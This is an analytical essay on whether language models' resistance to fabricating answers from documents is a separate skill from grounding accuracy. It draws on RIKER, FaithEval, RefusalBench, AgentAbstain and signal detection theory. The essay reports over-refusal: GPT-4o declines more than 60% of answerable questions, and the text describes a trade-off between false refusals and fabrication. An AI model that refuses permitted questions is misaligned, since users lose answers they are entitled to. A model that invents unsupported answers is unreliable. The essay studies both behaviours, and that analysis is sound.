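Maverick, Scout and Llama 3.3 70B have similar Gaps, but only Maverick fabricates much more than its grounding accuracy predicts. Llama 3.3 70B fabricates about as often as a typical model with similarly low grounding accuracy. Models are typically 11 points from the line, so Scout isn't unusual either.

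The Gap gives absurd results for weak models. Granite 4.0 H Micro found 46% of the answers that existed and made up answers to 54% of the questions that had none, for a Gap of +0.1. Llama 3.2 1B has a Gap of −38, because it gets 85% of the answerable questions wrong and can't do much worse on the others. Both meet Roig's cut-off for "well-calibrated" models, although he doesn't list them as such.

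### Two examples that reversed

In January, Roig's main example of separate abilities was DeepSeek V3.1. On the expanded test, its grounding accuracy was 95.1%, second only to GLM 4.5, but its fabrication rate was 17.3%, about eight times GLM 4.5's 2.1%. A line through the ten models predicts a fabrication rate of about 12.5% at that level of grounding accuracy, so even then DeepSeek V3.1 was only about 5 percentage points above the line and not a striking outlier.

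In March, the same model appears among the well-calibrated ones, with 97.22% grounding accuracy and 6.35% fabrication. It now fabricates less than its grounding accuracy predicts, so the model that was the best example of two capabilities now fits the pattern of high grounding accuracy with low fabrication.

The 6.35% comes from NVIDIA H200 processors. On AMD MI300X processors, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated answers to 14.38% of the questions, and the rate was identical at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Changing the temperature should change at least a few replies out of a thousand, and on the NVIDIA machines it did. Roig attributes the AMD figure to a fault in how the software ran the model. The AMD servers used a version of that software about two months older. He hasn't confirmed that explanation, and he recalls earlier measurements in which the NVIDIA machines seemed to do worse until he controlled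 for software versions.

The explanation is plausible because no other model differed this much between processors. But it also casts doubt on the January result. In the January paper, Roig thanks Signal65 for servers with AMD MI300X processors. He doesn't say which machines ran DeepSeek V3.1, but if the model ran on those servers, the same fault may have inflated the 17.3% figure.

Qwen3 Next 80B changed even more. In January's main test, its grounding accuracy was 91.4% and its fabrication rate was 40.9%. These figures are weaker evidence for two capabilities than they look, because the test had only about eleven unanswerable questions and the standard error of the fabrication rate could be as large as 15 points. Roig suspected that the small number of questions explained the high rate. The rate fell to 19.9% in the expanded test and to 7.04% in March, when the model was in the well-calibrated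 group.

A shortage of questions can explain the first drop but not the second. In the expanded test, Qwen3 Next fabricated between 18.0% and 21.7% of the time on each of the four question sets, so different questions about the same documents gave similar results. Something else must have changed between the studies, such as the documents, the software or the temperature, but Roig doesn't investigate which.

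The problem isn't limited to these two models. Between January and March, the fabrication rate changed by more than 10 points for four of the ten models in the expanded test. It fell for DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Next and Granite 4 Small, and rose from 38.8% to 53.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. In January, Roig noted that the newer Llama 3.3 70B fabricated more than Llama 3.1 70B, but in March the order was reversed. A 10-point difference between two models in a single study is therefore weak evidence that one fabricates more than the other, however many tokens the study used. The 46-point difference between GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B is stronger evidence.

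### Model families and the role of training

Roig argues that a model's family predicts its fabrication rate better than its size does. Among the Llama 3 models, the rate did not fall steadily with size. In the best case, the version with 8 billion weights fabricated 39.98% of the time, the 70-billion version 49.50% and the 405-billion version 26.51%. Both MiniMax models fabricated less than 7% of the time. He infers from this pattern that fabrication resistance is "largely a training-time property" and probably a separately trained capability.

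Fabrication rates vary more within model families than he suggests. GLM 4.7 had a best-case rate of 16.27%, nearly 14 times GLM 4.5's, although he writes that the GLM family achieves low fabrication across all variants. He also places the Qwen family between 20% and 27% across multiple sizes. Ten of the sixteen Qwen entries are in or very near that range, but the other six range from 7% to 57%, so belonging to the Qwen family is a poor predictor of how often a model fabricates.

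Roig doesn't measure the effect of training, and he doesn't know how the developers trained these models. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B differ in their training data, their internal design and many other ways. Any of these differences could have affected fabrication, and he can't separate their effects by comparing the two models. His inference is a reasonable guess from the differences he observed, but only an experiment that changes the training of one model could test it directly.

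Successive versions of a model are somewhat better evidence than different families, because they usually have more in common. In the March results, they don't all change in the same way:

| Earlier and later version | Grounding accuracy | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 | 88.2% → 97.2% | 28.9% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3 4B and its 2507 version | 80.2% → 88.2% | 57.4% → 25.9% |
| MiniMax M2 and M2.1 | 96.6% → 98.2% | 6.7% → 5.3% |
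| GLM 4.6 and 4.7 | 94.1% → 95.3% | 7.0% → 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B | 90.0% → 80.5% | 53.0% → 41.7% |

In the first three pairs, both scores improved. This could mean that one underlying ability improved, or that the developers worked on two separate abilities. The Qwen3 4B pair shows that a model can fabricate far less without getting larger, which supports Roig's view that size isn't decisive. But the later version is also better at finding information in a document, so the pair doesn't show that fabrication resistance was trained separately.

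The last two pairs are harder to explain if there is only one ability. GLM 4.7 finds information about as well as GLM 4.6 but fabricates more than twice as often. Llama 3.3 70B is worse than its predecessor at finding information but fabricates less. The Llama result deserves less weight because Llama 3.3 70B fabricated more than its predecessor in the January test.

### Differences that persist across both studies

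If differences in fabrication came only from grounding accuracy and random error, a model that fabricated more than its accuracy predicted in January would have an even chance of fabricating less than predicted in March. One can check this for the ten models in the expanded test by fitting a line to their scores in each study and measuring each model's distance above or below it.

Llama 3.1 70B was above the line both times, by 11 points in January and 31 in March. Llama 3.3 70B was also above it both times, by less than 10 points. GLM 4.5 and GLM 4.6 were below it in both studies. DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Next were each above it in one study and below it in the other. Across all ten models, the distances from the line in January and March have a correlation of 0.74. Without Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation falls to about 0.54, which is very uncertain for nine models. Still, the figures suggest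 that some models have a lasting tendency to fabricate more or less than their reading would predict. That tendency could come from a second ability or from a difference in how readily they answer.

The expanded test didn't include GLM 4.5 Air or Llama 4 Maverick, so their only earlier results come from January's main test, which had about eleven unanswerable questions. Those results match March's fairly well. In January, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated 6.8% of the time and Maverick 28.4%, which is almost exactly Maverick's March rate.

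These outliers matter, even though the two scores are substantially correlated across models. Based on its grounding accuracy alone, Llama 3.1 70B would have been expected in March to invent answers to about a quarter of the unanswerable questions, but it invented answers to half of them.

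## Do other tests find the same separation?

All these scores come from RIKER, whose generated documents might suit some models better than others. Other researchers have used published texts and different kinds of unanswerable questions. Some also tested closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Roig left out.

### The same question with and without its answer

A simple test is to ask a question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a version that doesn't. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) did this with 18 chat models available by September 2024. The researchers took questions from ten existing reading tests and used a language model to edit each passage so that it no longer supported the answer. In one example, the passage reports how many Dallas commuters shared cars or took public transport in 2015, but the question is about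 2009. The models were told to reply "unknown" if the passage had no answer.

All 18 models scored lower on the edited passages, by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, had the largest drop. It answered 75.8% of the questions correctly with the original passages, close to the best model's 80.1%, but gave the correct reply, "unknown", only 7.4% of the time with the edited ones.

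Ming and colleagues conclude that a high score on the original passages isn't associated with a high score on the edited ones. Phi-3-medium is a striking example, but one example isn't enough to show that the two scores are unrelated. Llama 3.1 70B is just as striking in Roig's March results, even though the two scores there have a correlation of −0.69.

The researchers added the "unknown" instruction only for the edited passages, so their results don't show how much it would have lowered accuracy on the original ones. When they gave two models a similar instruction, to reply "conflict" if a passage gave more than one answer, accuracy on ordinary passages fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

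A model that gives a specific answer to a question about an edited passage may not be inventing it either, because many of the questions are about public facts that the model may know from training. Ming and colleagues also measured how much models rely on this knowledge when a document conflicts with it. They wrote passages that contradict school science, such as one claiming that wood floats because it is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly with no passage. When given a passage that supported a false answer and told to use only that passage, it gave that answer 47.5% of the time.

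If a model often relies on what it learned in training when a passage contradicts it, it will probably do the same when the passage contains no answer. Its reply may then be true even though the passage doesn't support it. RIKER avoids this problem because its leases are fictional. FaithEval's results are therefore weaker evidence about fabrication than they appear from the 7.4% figure.

### Removing failures to find

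*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which failing to find the answer should play little part. It starts with 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches paired with Wikipedia passages. The questions were chosen because nine of the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had all answered them correctly. If one of those models then failed on an altered version, the alteration was probably the reason.

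The researchers had 176 strategies for altering the question or the passage, in six categories and at three levels of severity. The lightest alterations leave the question answerable, so a model that declines to answer is too cautious. The medium and severe ones make it unanswerable. For example, one passage says the East India Company gained a foothold in India in 1611. To make the question ambiguous, the researchers changed "the East India Company" in the question to "the company" and added a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to the passage.

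Four language models wrote the alterations, and the researchers kept only those that all four approved. An expert checked a sample of 180 and accepted 93.1%. The test has 1,600 questions, 536 of them answerable. A second test has 1,506 questions, each with ten passages instead of one, and some of the passages are irrelevant. The expert accepted 88.3% of a sample from that test.

A model that declines must also give a code for what is wrong. The table below applies the six categories to Hale's lease and shows how often, on average, the models answered an unanswerable question. The last column shows how often they declined and gave the right code.

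| Category | Example | Answered anyway, one passage | Answered anyway, ten passages | Right code, one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "How much is the deposit?", in a lease with two deposits | 50% | 32% | 31% |
| Contradiction | Two clauses give different rents | 12% | 44% | 83% |
| Missing information | "What is the pet deposit?" | 12% | 57% | 88% |
| False premise | "What does the tenant pay for water?" | 4% | 12% | 53% |
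| Wrong level of detail | "What is the average rent on Mill Lane?" | 6% | 53% | 8% |
| Not a factual question | "Is it a nice flat?" | 10% | 33% | 50% |

The main score, refusal accuracy, is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the right code. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score with a single passage, at 73.0%. With ten passages it scored 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score, at 47.4%.

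These scores understate how well the models abstained. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable single-passage questions, but when it correctly declined, it gave the right code only 54.1% of the time, so its refusal accuracy was about 52%. The 4.3% figure is much more useful for comparison with Roig's fabrication rate. It still isn't quite the same measure, because a model that answers an ambiguous question may be choosing one of two real deposits without inventing anything.

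### Detecting a problem and naming it

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that refusing consists of two skills, detecting that something is wrong and identifying what it is. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model that detects problems well but identifies them poorly.

The evidence for a separate naming skill is weaker than it looks, because some categories overlap. If a model is given one lease and asked for the average rent on Mill Lane, it can reasonably decline because the information is missing. For questions at the wrong level of detail, the models gave the missing-information code 82% of the time, which the researchers marked wrong. That accounts for most of the low score of 8%. The naming score therefore partly measures whether a model sorts problems into the same categories as the researchers.

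The detection results are better evidence that more than one skill is involved. With a single passage, models answered 4% of the questions with a false premise but half of the ambiguous ones. A model can find a company and a date and still not notice that another company fits too, so missing an ambiguity doesn't have to be a failure to find information.

FaithEval contains a similar contrast. When Ming and colleagues gave models passages that supported two different answers, the GPT-4 models reported a conflict 89% of the time on average, and the Phi-3 models about 6%. All 18 models, including the GPT-4 models, had trouble when the passages didn't contain the answer. Recognizing a conflict may require different abilities from recognizing that an answer is missing, although the two tasks also used different instructions.

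### A trade-off between two kinds of error

GPT-4o had a low rate of answering questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

Muhamed and colleagues report the same trade-off across the models. Models that wrongly refused less often usually answered more of the unanswerable questions, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two rates.

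This is close to the reverse of Roig's pattern, in which models that answered more of the answerable questions correctly generally fabricated less. The two results are compatible if both reading skill and readiness to answer matter. Roig's 35 models differ greatly in reading skill, and a model that reads poorly loses points on both answerable and unanswerable questions. In RefusalBench, the strongest models could all read the original passages, so more of the variation comes from differences in readiness to answer, which push the two scores in opposite directions. If this explanation is right, one ability combined with an answer threshold that varies between models would produce both results.

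The prompt offered a choice of refusal codes and may have made the models more cautious than usual, as it did when Thakur and colleagues used it. It can't fully explain GPT-4o's refusals, because the other models received the same instructions and some refused far less.

A change in the threshold for answering also can't explain the effect of moving from one passage to ten. The average share of unanswerable questions that models answered, weighted by the number of questions in each category, rose from about 14% to 35%. False refusals rose too, from about 34% to 46%. They would have fallen if the models had only become more likely to answer, so the models had become worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

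That is evidence for a shared ability, because a model with ten passages has to find the relevant one before it can either answer or decline. Muhamed and colleagues describe cases in which irrelevant passages misled a model about the meaning of a question. In one, a passage about a "charging foul" in sport interfered with a question about credit charges. The ten-passage test uses different questions and a different mix of alterations, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But false premises, which models handled best, make up a third of its unanswerable questions, so the mix probably makes the drop look smaller than it was.

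The ten-passage test covers five subject areas, including health, law and finance. In none of them did the same model come first in both answer quality and refusal accuracy. This isn't strong evidence that the abilities are separate. If nine models were ranked on two unrelated scores, there would be about a 55% chance that no model came first on both in any of the five areas. Looking only at first places also reveals little about the rest of the rankings, and a trade-off between caution and helpfulness would make it even less likely for one model to come first on both.

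### Do larger models refuse better?

Muhamed and colleagues claim that refusal "scales independently from answer accuracy". They base this on three families of open models, tested with single passages:

| Family and range of sizes | Answer accuracy | Refusal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5 to 72 billion weights | Jumps from 13.0% at 4 billion to 56.1% at 7 billion | Below 17% at every size |
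| OLMo-2, 1 to 32 billion | Peaks at 52.4% at 7 billion, then falls | Rises from 5.1% to 19.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion | Falls slightly | Roughly triples |

Answer accuracy and refusal accuracy clearly don't rise together here. But refusal accuracy is a poor measure for models this weak, because a low score could mean either that a model kept inventing answers or that it declined and chose the wrong code. A program that declined every question and picked one of the six codes at random would score about 17%. Every Qwen model scored below that, and the best OLMo model scored only just above it. These models were also not among the nine that had to answer every original question correctly, so their failures on answerable questions may include reading errors.

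The Llama result looks more like the trade-off already described. The larger model declined more of the unanswerable questions with the right code but answered slightly fewer of the answerable ones. It may have been better at choosing codes, more cautious, or both.

FaithEval avoids the problem with codes, since a model only has to reply "unknown". Larger models abstained more reliably on it than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1 70B scored 10.3 percentage points higher than the small Llama 3.1, and Ming and colleagues saw the same trend in the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Across families, size predicted abstention poorly. Roig found the opposite order for Llama, with the 8-billion-parameter model fabricating less than Llama 3.1 70B. It is risky to draw a general rule about size from either test, since the order of two related models can reverse between them.

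#### A comparison of two kinds of training

Muhamed and colleagues also compared versions of OLMo-2 that were trained differently. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points, from the SFT version to the DPO version.

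| Size of OLMo-2 | Answer accuracy | Refusal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +10.4 | −4.0 |
| 7 billion | −4.0 | +11.6 |
| 13 billion | +16.2 | +2.9 |
| 32 billion | +18.1 | +0.9 |

The researchers write that DPO improved refusal at every model size, but their chart shows that refusal accuracy fell for the smallest model. On average, DPO raised answer accuracy by 10.2 points and refusal accuracy by only 2.8.

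In the two smaller models, one score rose and the other fell, as expected if the training mainly changed how readily they answered. The two larger models are harder to explain this way, because their answer accuracy rose by 16 to 18 points and greater readiness alone should have lowered their refusal accuracy. Either they became better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, or they became better at choosing codes and this hid the loss. The results don't show which, because they cover only four models and the score mixes both skills.

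### Can models show where their answers came from?

FaithEval and RefusalBench tested models that are now old. Two other tests cover newer closed models, but they measure a related ability, finding the evidence for an answer. Neither includes unanswerable questions, so neither measures how often models fabricate. Still, if abstaining depends mainly on knowing whether the evidence exists, a model's skill at finding evidence should affect how well it abstains.

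*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents averaging 41 pages. It excluded questions that a language model could answer without the documents, which reduces the role of knowledge from training. Models had to answer each question and mark the paragraph, table or image that supported their answer. Another language model scored the answers and how well the marked evidence supported them. A stricter score gives credit only when both the answer and the evidence are good.

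| Model | Answers | Evidence | Both good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 83.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 67.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 35.3 | 22.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus answered almost equally well, but Gemini's evidence was far better. Imprecise marking explains little of this. An imprecise outline around the right element caused at most 5% of a model's failures on the stricter score, while 35% to 52% came from marking the wrong page or the wrong element.

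Even so, the two abilities are related. Across the 20 models, answer and evidence scores have a correlation of 0.61, calculated from the overall results, so evidence scores account for about 37% of the variation in answer scores. Roig's results also combine a moderate correlation with sharply contrasting pairs.

When Ma and colleagues compared individual answers, they found that better evidence tended to go with better answers once the evidence score passed about 30 out of 100. They then made the search easier for four Qwen models. Supplying only the pages with the evidence raised answer scores by 2.0 to 5.3 points. On questions with several documents, supplying only the relevant document raised scores by 5.0 to 13.4 points.

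The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* takes this to show that accurate source information directly improves answers. Ma and colleagues more cautiously call the evidence preliminary. They did the searching for the models, so the experiment shows that models answer better with less irrelevant text. It doesn't show that training a model to cite its sources would improve its answers, let alone make it abstain when there is no source.

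Their method could be extended to test that. They hid one piece of evidence at a time and checked whether a model could still answer correctly, to find out which pieces were essential. When it couldn't, hiding that piece had in effect made the question unanswerable from the remaining text. Scoring whether models abstain on those versions would show whether the models that locate evidence best are also the most likely to abstain when it is missing.

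#### Correct answers without enough evidence

In *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027), a model has to inspect a database and name the source of a fault. In one example, a company's reported daily revenue is $124 million when it should be $127 million, because an earlier step used the previous day's exchange rates. The researchers plant the fault and record everything the model inspects. They call a correct answer unsupported if the model inspected fewer than half of the items on the path from the fault to the wrong figure.

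They gave seven recent models the same 64 tasks twice:

| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.0% |

The unsupported share was not clearly lower for more accurate models, although it should be if gathering evidence and finding the answer are a single ability. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct more than three times as often as Gemini 3.5 Flash, but their unsupported shares were nearly equal. The rank correlation between accuracy and the unsupported share was −0.25, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.59).

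However, seven models are too few to rule out a real relationship, and Gemini's 16.0% is only 4 answers out of 25. Kwok and colleagues also ran a regression on all 431 correct answers, which gave an estimate in the opposite direction. For each standard deviation increase in accuracy, the odds that a correct answer was unsupported rose by a factor of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval is 0.92 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with a slight fall, no change or more than a doubling.

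The kind of fault mattered more than the model. All 75 unsupported answers came from tasks with an explicit error, such as a failed test, and the models seem to have guessed the cause from the wording of the error. That shortcut wasn't available in the tasks where a figure was wrong but nothing reported an error, and all 105 correct answers there had enough evidence. A question about a missing pet deposit offers a similar shortcut.

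A model may also inspect evidence without relying on it. In a small pilot with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kwok and colleagues hid the relevant evidence whenever the model tried to open it. Of 17 answers that had been correct and supported, only 2 changed. The model may have found the same information elsewhere or never needed it.

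## Is refusing to fabricate a skill, or a matter of how readily a model answers?

A language model could lower its fabrication rate by abstaining more often, without getting any better at telling which questions the documents answer. At the extreme, a program that always replies "not in the documents" would never fabricate an answer. GPT-4o may have done some of this on RefusalBench, since it refused many questions that the documents answered.

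A model with more skill could fabricate less and still answer nearly every question whose answer is in the documents. Low fabrication rates probably come from a mix of skill and caution, so the useful question is how much each contributes. Psychologists developed a method for separating the two decades ago, for experiments on perception.

### Signal detection theory

In a hearing test, some trials contain a faint tone and others contain only noise, and the listener presses a button when she hears a tone. She could catch every tone by always pressing the button, or avoid all false alarms by never pressing it, without being able to hear. Signal detection theory therefore uses both the *hit rate*, H, which is the share of trials with a tone on which she presses the button, and the *false-alarm rate*, FA, which is the share of trials without a tone on which she presses it.

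The theory assumes that every trial gives the listener some amount of evidence for a tone. The amount varies randomly around an average, following a bell curve, and the average is higher when there is a tone. She presses the button when the evidence exceeds her threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is how far the threshold lies above or below the midpoint between them. If the two bell curves are equally wide, then

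d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a share of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

For questions about a document, the signal is an answer in the text, giving an answer corresponds to pressing the button, and a fabrication is a false alarm. A model with a positive criterion c leans toward abstaining, and one with a negative c leans toward answering. The table shows how the results change for a model with a d′ of 2 when only its criterion changes.

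| Criterion | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% |
| +0.5 | 69% | 7% |

The fabrication rate falls by more than three quarters from the first row to the last, but the model is no better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

The program that always abstains has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, so z is infinite for both. Researchers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of questions of each kind. With 126 questions of each kind, the program then has a d′ of 0, meaning no skill, and a c of about +2.7, meaning an extreme bias toward abstaining.

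### GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B

The same formulas can be applied to Roig's best example, with grounding accuracy as the hit rate and fabrication as the false-alarm rate:

| Model | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.47% | 3.37% | 1.37 | −1.83 | 3.20 | +0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.18% | 49.50% | 1.29 | −0.01 | 1.30 | −0.64 |

Llama answers more readily than GLM, but it also seems much worse at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If Llama kept its d′ of 1.304 but fabricated only 3.37% of the time, as GLM does, its z(H) would be 1.304 − 1.829 = −0.525. It would then correctly answer only about 30% of the answerable questions, compared with 91% for GLM.

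A smaller change in caution would also reduce fabrication. If Llama had GLM's criterion of +0.23 and kept its own d′, it would fabricate 19% of the time instead of 49.5%, but its grounding accuracy would fall from 90% to 66%.

The table uses Roig's best-case scores, but the result is similar at the settings with the best overall accuracy. At those settings, GLM has a d′ of 2.92 and a c of +0.12, while Llama has a d′ of 1.20 and a c of −0.68.

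A more serious problem is that the theory counts any answer to an answerable question as a hit, right or wrong, whereas grounding accuracy counts only correct answers. A model that gives the security deposit as the rent, for example, would score a hit. If half of each model's errors on answerable questions were refusals and half were wrong answers, d′ would be about 3.5 for GLM and 1.7 for Llama, which is still a large difference. But suppose that all of GLM's errors were refusals and nearly all of Llama's were wrong answers. Llama would then have the same d′ as GLM if it answered 99.93% of the answerable questions, which means fewer than one refusal in about 1,000 replies. That is an extreme case, but Roig doesn't report refusals separately, so his published scores can't rule it out.

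*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test of whether models could distinguish word pairs they had generated from pairs they had received. The hit rate was so close to 100% that it barely varied, so d′ and c both followed the false-alarm rate, and a model could get a high d′ just by rarely raising a false alarm. GLM and Llama also have almost the same hit rate, so the differences in their d′ and c come almost entirely from their fabrication rates. If the errors that lower their hit rates are mostly refusals, the higher d′ still means that GLM is better at telling the questions apart. If those errors are mostly wrong answers, the true hit rates may be too close to 100% to show whether GLM is better.

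The 30% figure also depends on the assumption that the bell curves are equally wide. If the evidence varied 1.25 times as much on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones, Llama would answer 44% of the answerable questions at GLM's fabrication rate. If it varied only 0.8 times as much, Llama would answer 16%.

#### Other pairs in Roig's results

Some pairs that seemed hard to explain with a single ability look different once we account for c. These figures come from the settings with the best overall accuracy.

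| Model | Grounding accuracy | Fabrication rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 53.0% | 1.2 | −0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 41.7% | 1.1 | −0.32 |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.1% | 7.0% | 3.0 | −0.04 |
| GLM 4.7 | 95.3% | 17.6% | 2.6 | −0.37 |
| MiniMax M2 | 96.6% | 6.7% | 3.3 | −0.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.7% | 2.4 | −0.64 |

Llama 3.3 70B has nearly the same d′ as its predecessor but a higher criterion, so greater caution would explain most of the difference between them. GLM 4.7 answers more readily than GLM 4.6 and is also worse at distinguishing questions the document answers from those it doesn't. A change in criterion alone would have raised the fabrication rate from GLM 4.6's 7% to about 13%, but GLM 4.7's rate is 17.6%. Maverick and MiniMax M2 also differ in both respects.

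These calculations can't show that the theory is right. It has two unknowns, d′ and c, and each model has two scores, so some pair of values will fit any model perfectly. The calculations do count against the idea that models differ only in how readily they answer, because d′ would then be the same for every model. But they are compatible with a single ability and a threshold that both vary between models. To test that explanation, researchers have to change a model's threshold and check whether d′ stays the same.

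### Can readiness change while skill stays the same?

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports such a test on a different task, telling AI-written texts from human ones. The researchers told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. The higher figure should make a model readier to answer "AI" without making it any better at spotting AI text.

In 48 of 72 comparisons, the criterion moved toward "AI". In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text, whichever share the researchers stated. Sensitivity (d′) changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Only 14 comparisons had no such near-uniform answers in any condition. The criterion moved reliably in all 14, and d′ in only 3. Stating a different share mostly changed how readily the model answered "AI", though it sometimes changed sensitivity too.

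*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar contrast for refusals of unsafe requests. A system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. In that study, refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm, so a model with a lower c refused more readily.

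*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies when models treat an action as warranted. One of its examples, from an existing test of tool use, shows why a single accuracy score can mislead. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, and Phi used it on most questions, including many where it shouldn't have.

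The researchers then built a test in which the strength of the evidence varies by known amounts. A typical question is whether it would be wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule calculates how much closer the humidifier would bring the room to normal. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's "Yes" answers. The curve's slope measures sensitivity, and the point where the curve crosses 50% measures the criterion.

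Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, as one would expect of a capability. The criterion was less predictable, and two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size, had criteria on opposite sides of neutral. Altering a model's activations could also shift the criterion. On the existing tool-use test, this raised the share of questions on which Mistral used the tool from 37% to 55% and lowered the criterion, c, from +0.39 to −0.13. Training models to imitate their altered versions also moved the criterion, without a significant change in sensitivity.

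But a model's readiness to answer doesn't seem to be fixed across tests. Dong and colleagues found that the criterion, c, on their test did not consistently predict the criterion on other tests. They also point out that c depends on a test's mix of questions. Llama 3.1 70B's value of −0.64 can be compared with GLM 4.5 Air's because both models answered the same questions about the same documents, but it might be quite different with other questions and documents.

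#### Abstaining from tasks

Unlike these experiments, *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied abstention itself. It applied signal detection theory to 17 models that could carry out tasks with software tools. Its automated system generated 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the model should complete it. In the other, a single change makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail that makes the request ambiguous or a contradiction between two sources.

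Some models were much better than others at telling when to abstain. Their d′ ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for the highest-scoring model. It would have been about the same for all of them if they had differed only in readiness to act.

Readiness made a difference as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 handled both versions correctly in almost the same share of pairs, 59.5% and 59.4%, but they made different mistakes:

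| Model | Completed tasks it should have | Abstained when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |

In some tasks, the reason to abstain came up only while the model was working. In 74% of the cases where a model failed to abstain from one of these tasks, a tool had already returned the relevant information. Better search alone would therefore not have prevented most of these failures. This doesn't prove that the model recognised the problem and ignored it, because a model can receive information without recognising its significance.

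These tasks are also harder to interpret than questions about a lease, because a model can rightly decide to try a task and still fail by using the tools badly. In their signal-detection analysis, Liu and colleagues therefore count whether the model abstained rather than whether it completed the task.

### Why might models be too ready to answer?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucination on the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so an unsure model loses nothing by guessing and might gain a point. The researchers compare this to students guessing in an exam.

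If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

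which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, but that doesn't match the formula.)

| Chance that the guess is right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | +0.60 |

Abstaining scores 0 under both rules, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing under the first rule and by guessing under the second only when it is more than 75% confident.

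"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular tests and finds that nine give no credit for abstaining. The paper argues that adding a few hallucination tests won't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that guesses would still score better on most of the other tests. It proposes changing how the main tests are scored instead.

This argument is about language models in general, though its main examples are questions such as someone's birthday, which a model has to answer from what it learned in training. Kalai and colleagues say it also applies to retrieval-augmented generation, because a model still gains by guessing when its search doesn't find a confident answer.

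That is true if every question in a test has an answer, because finding nothing then always means that the search missed something. But in a test like RIKER, "not in the documents" is the correct answer to some questions and earns a point. In the earlier example of a search that finds 90% of the facts, the fact is absent 91% of the time when the search finds nothing. Abstaining would then score 0.91 on average, while guessing would score at most 0.09.

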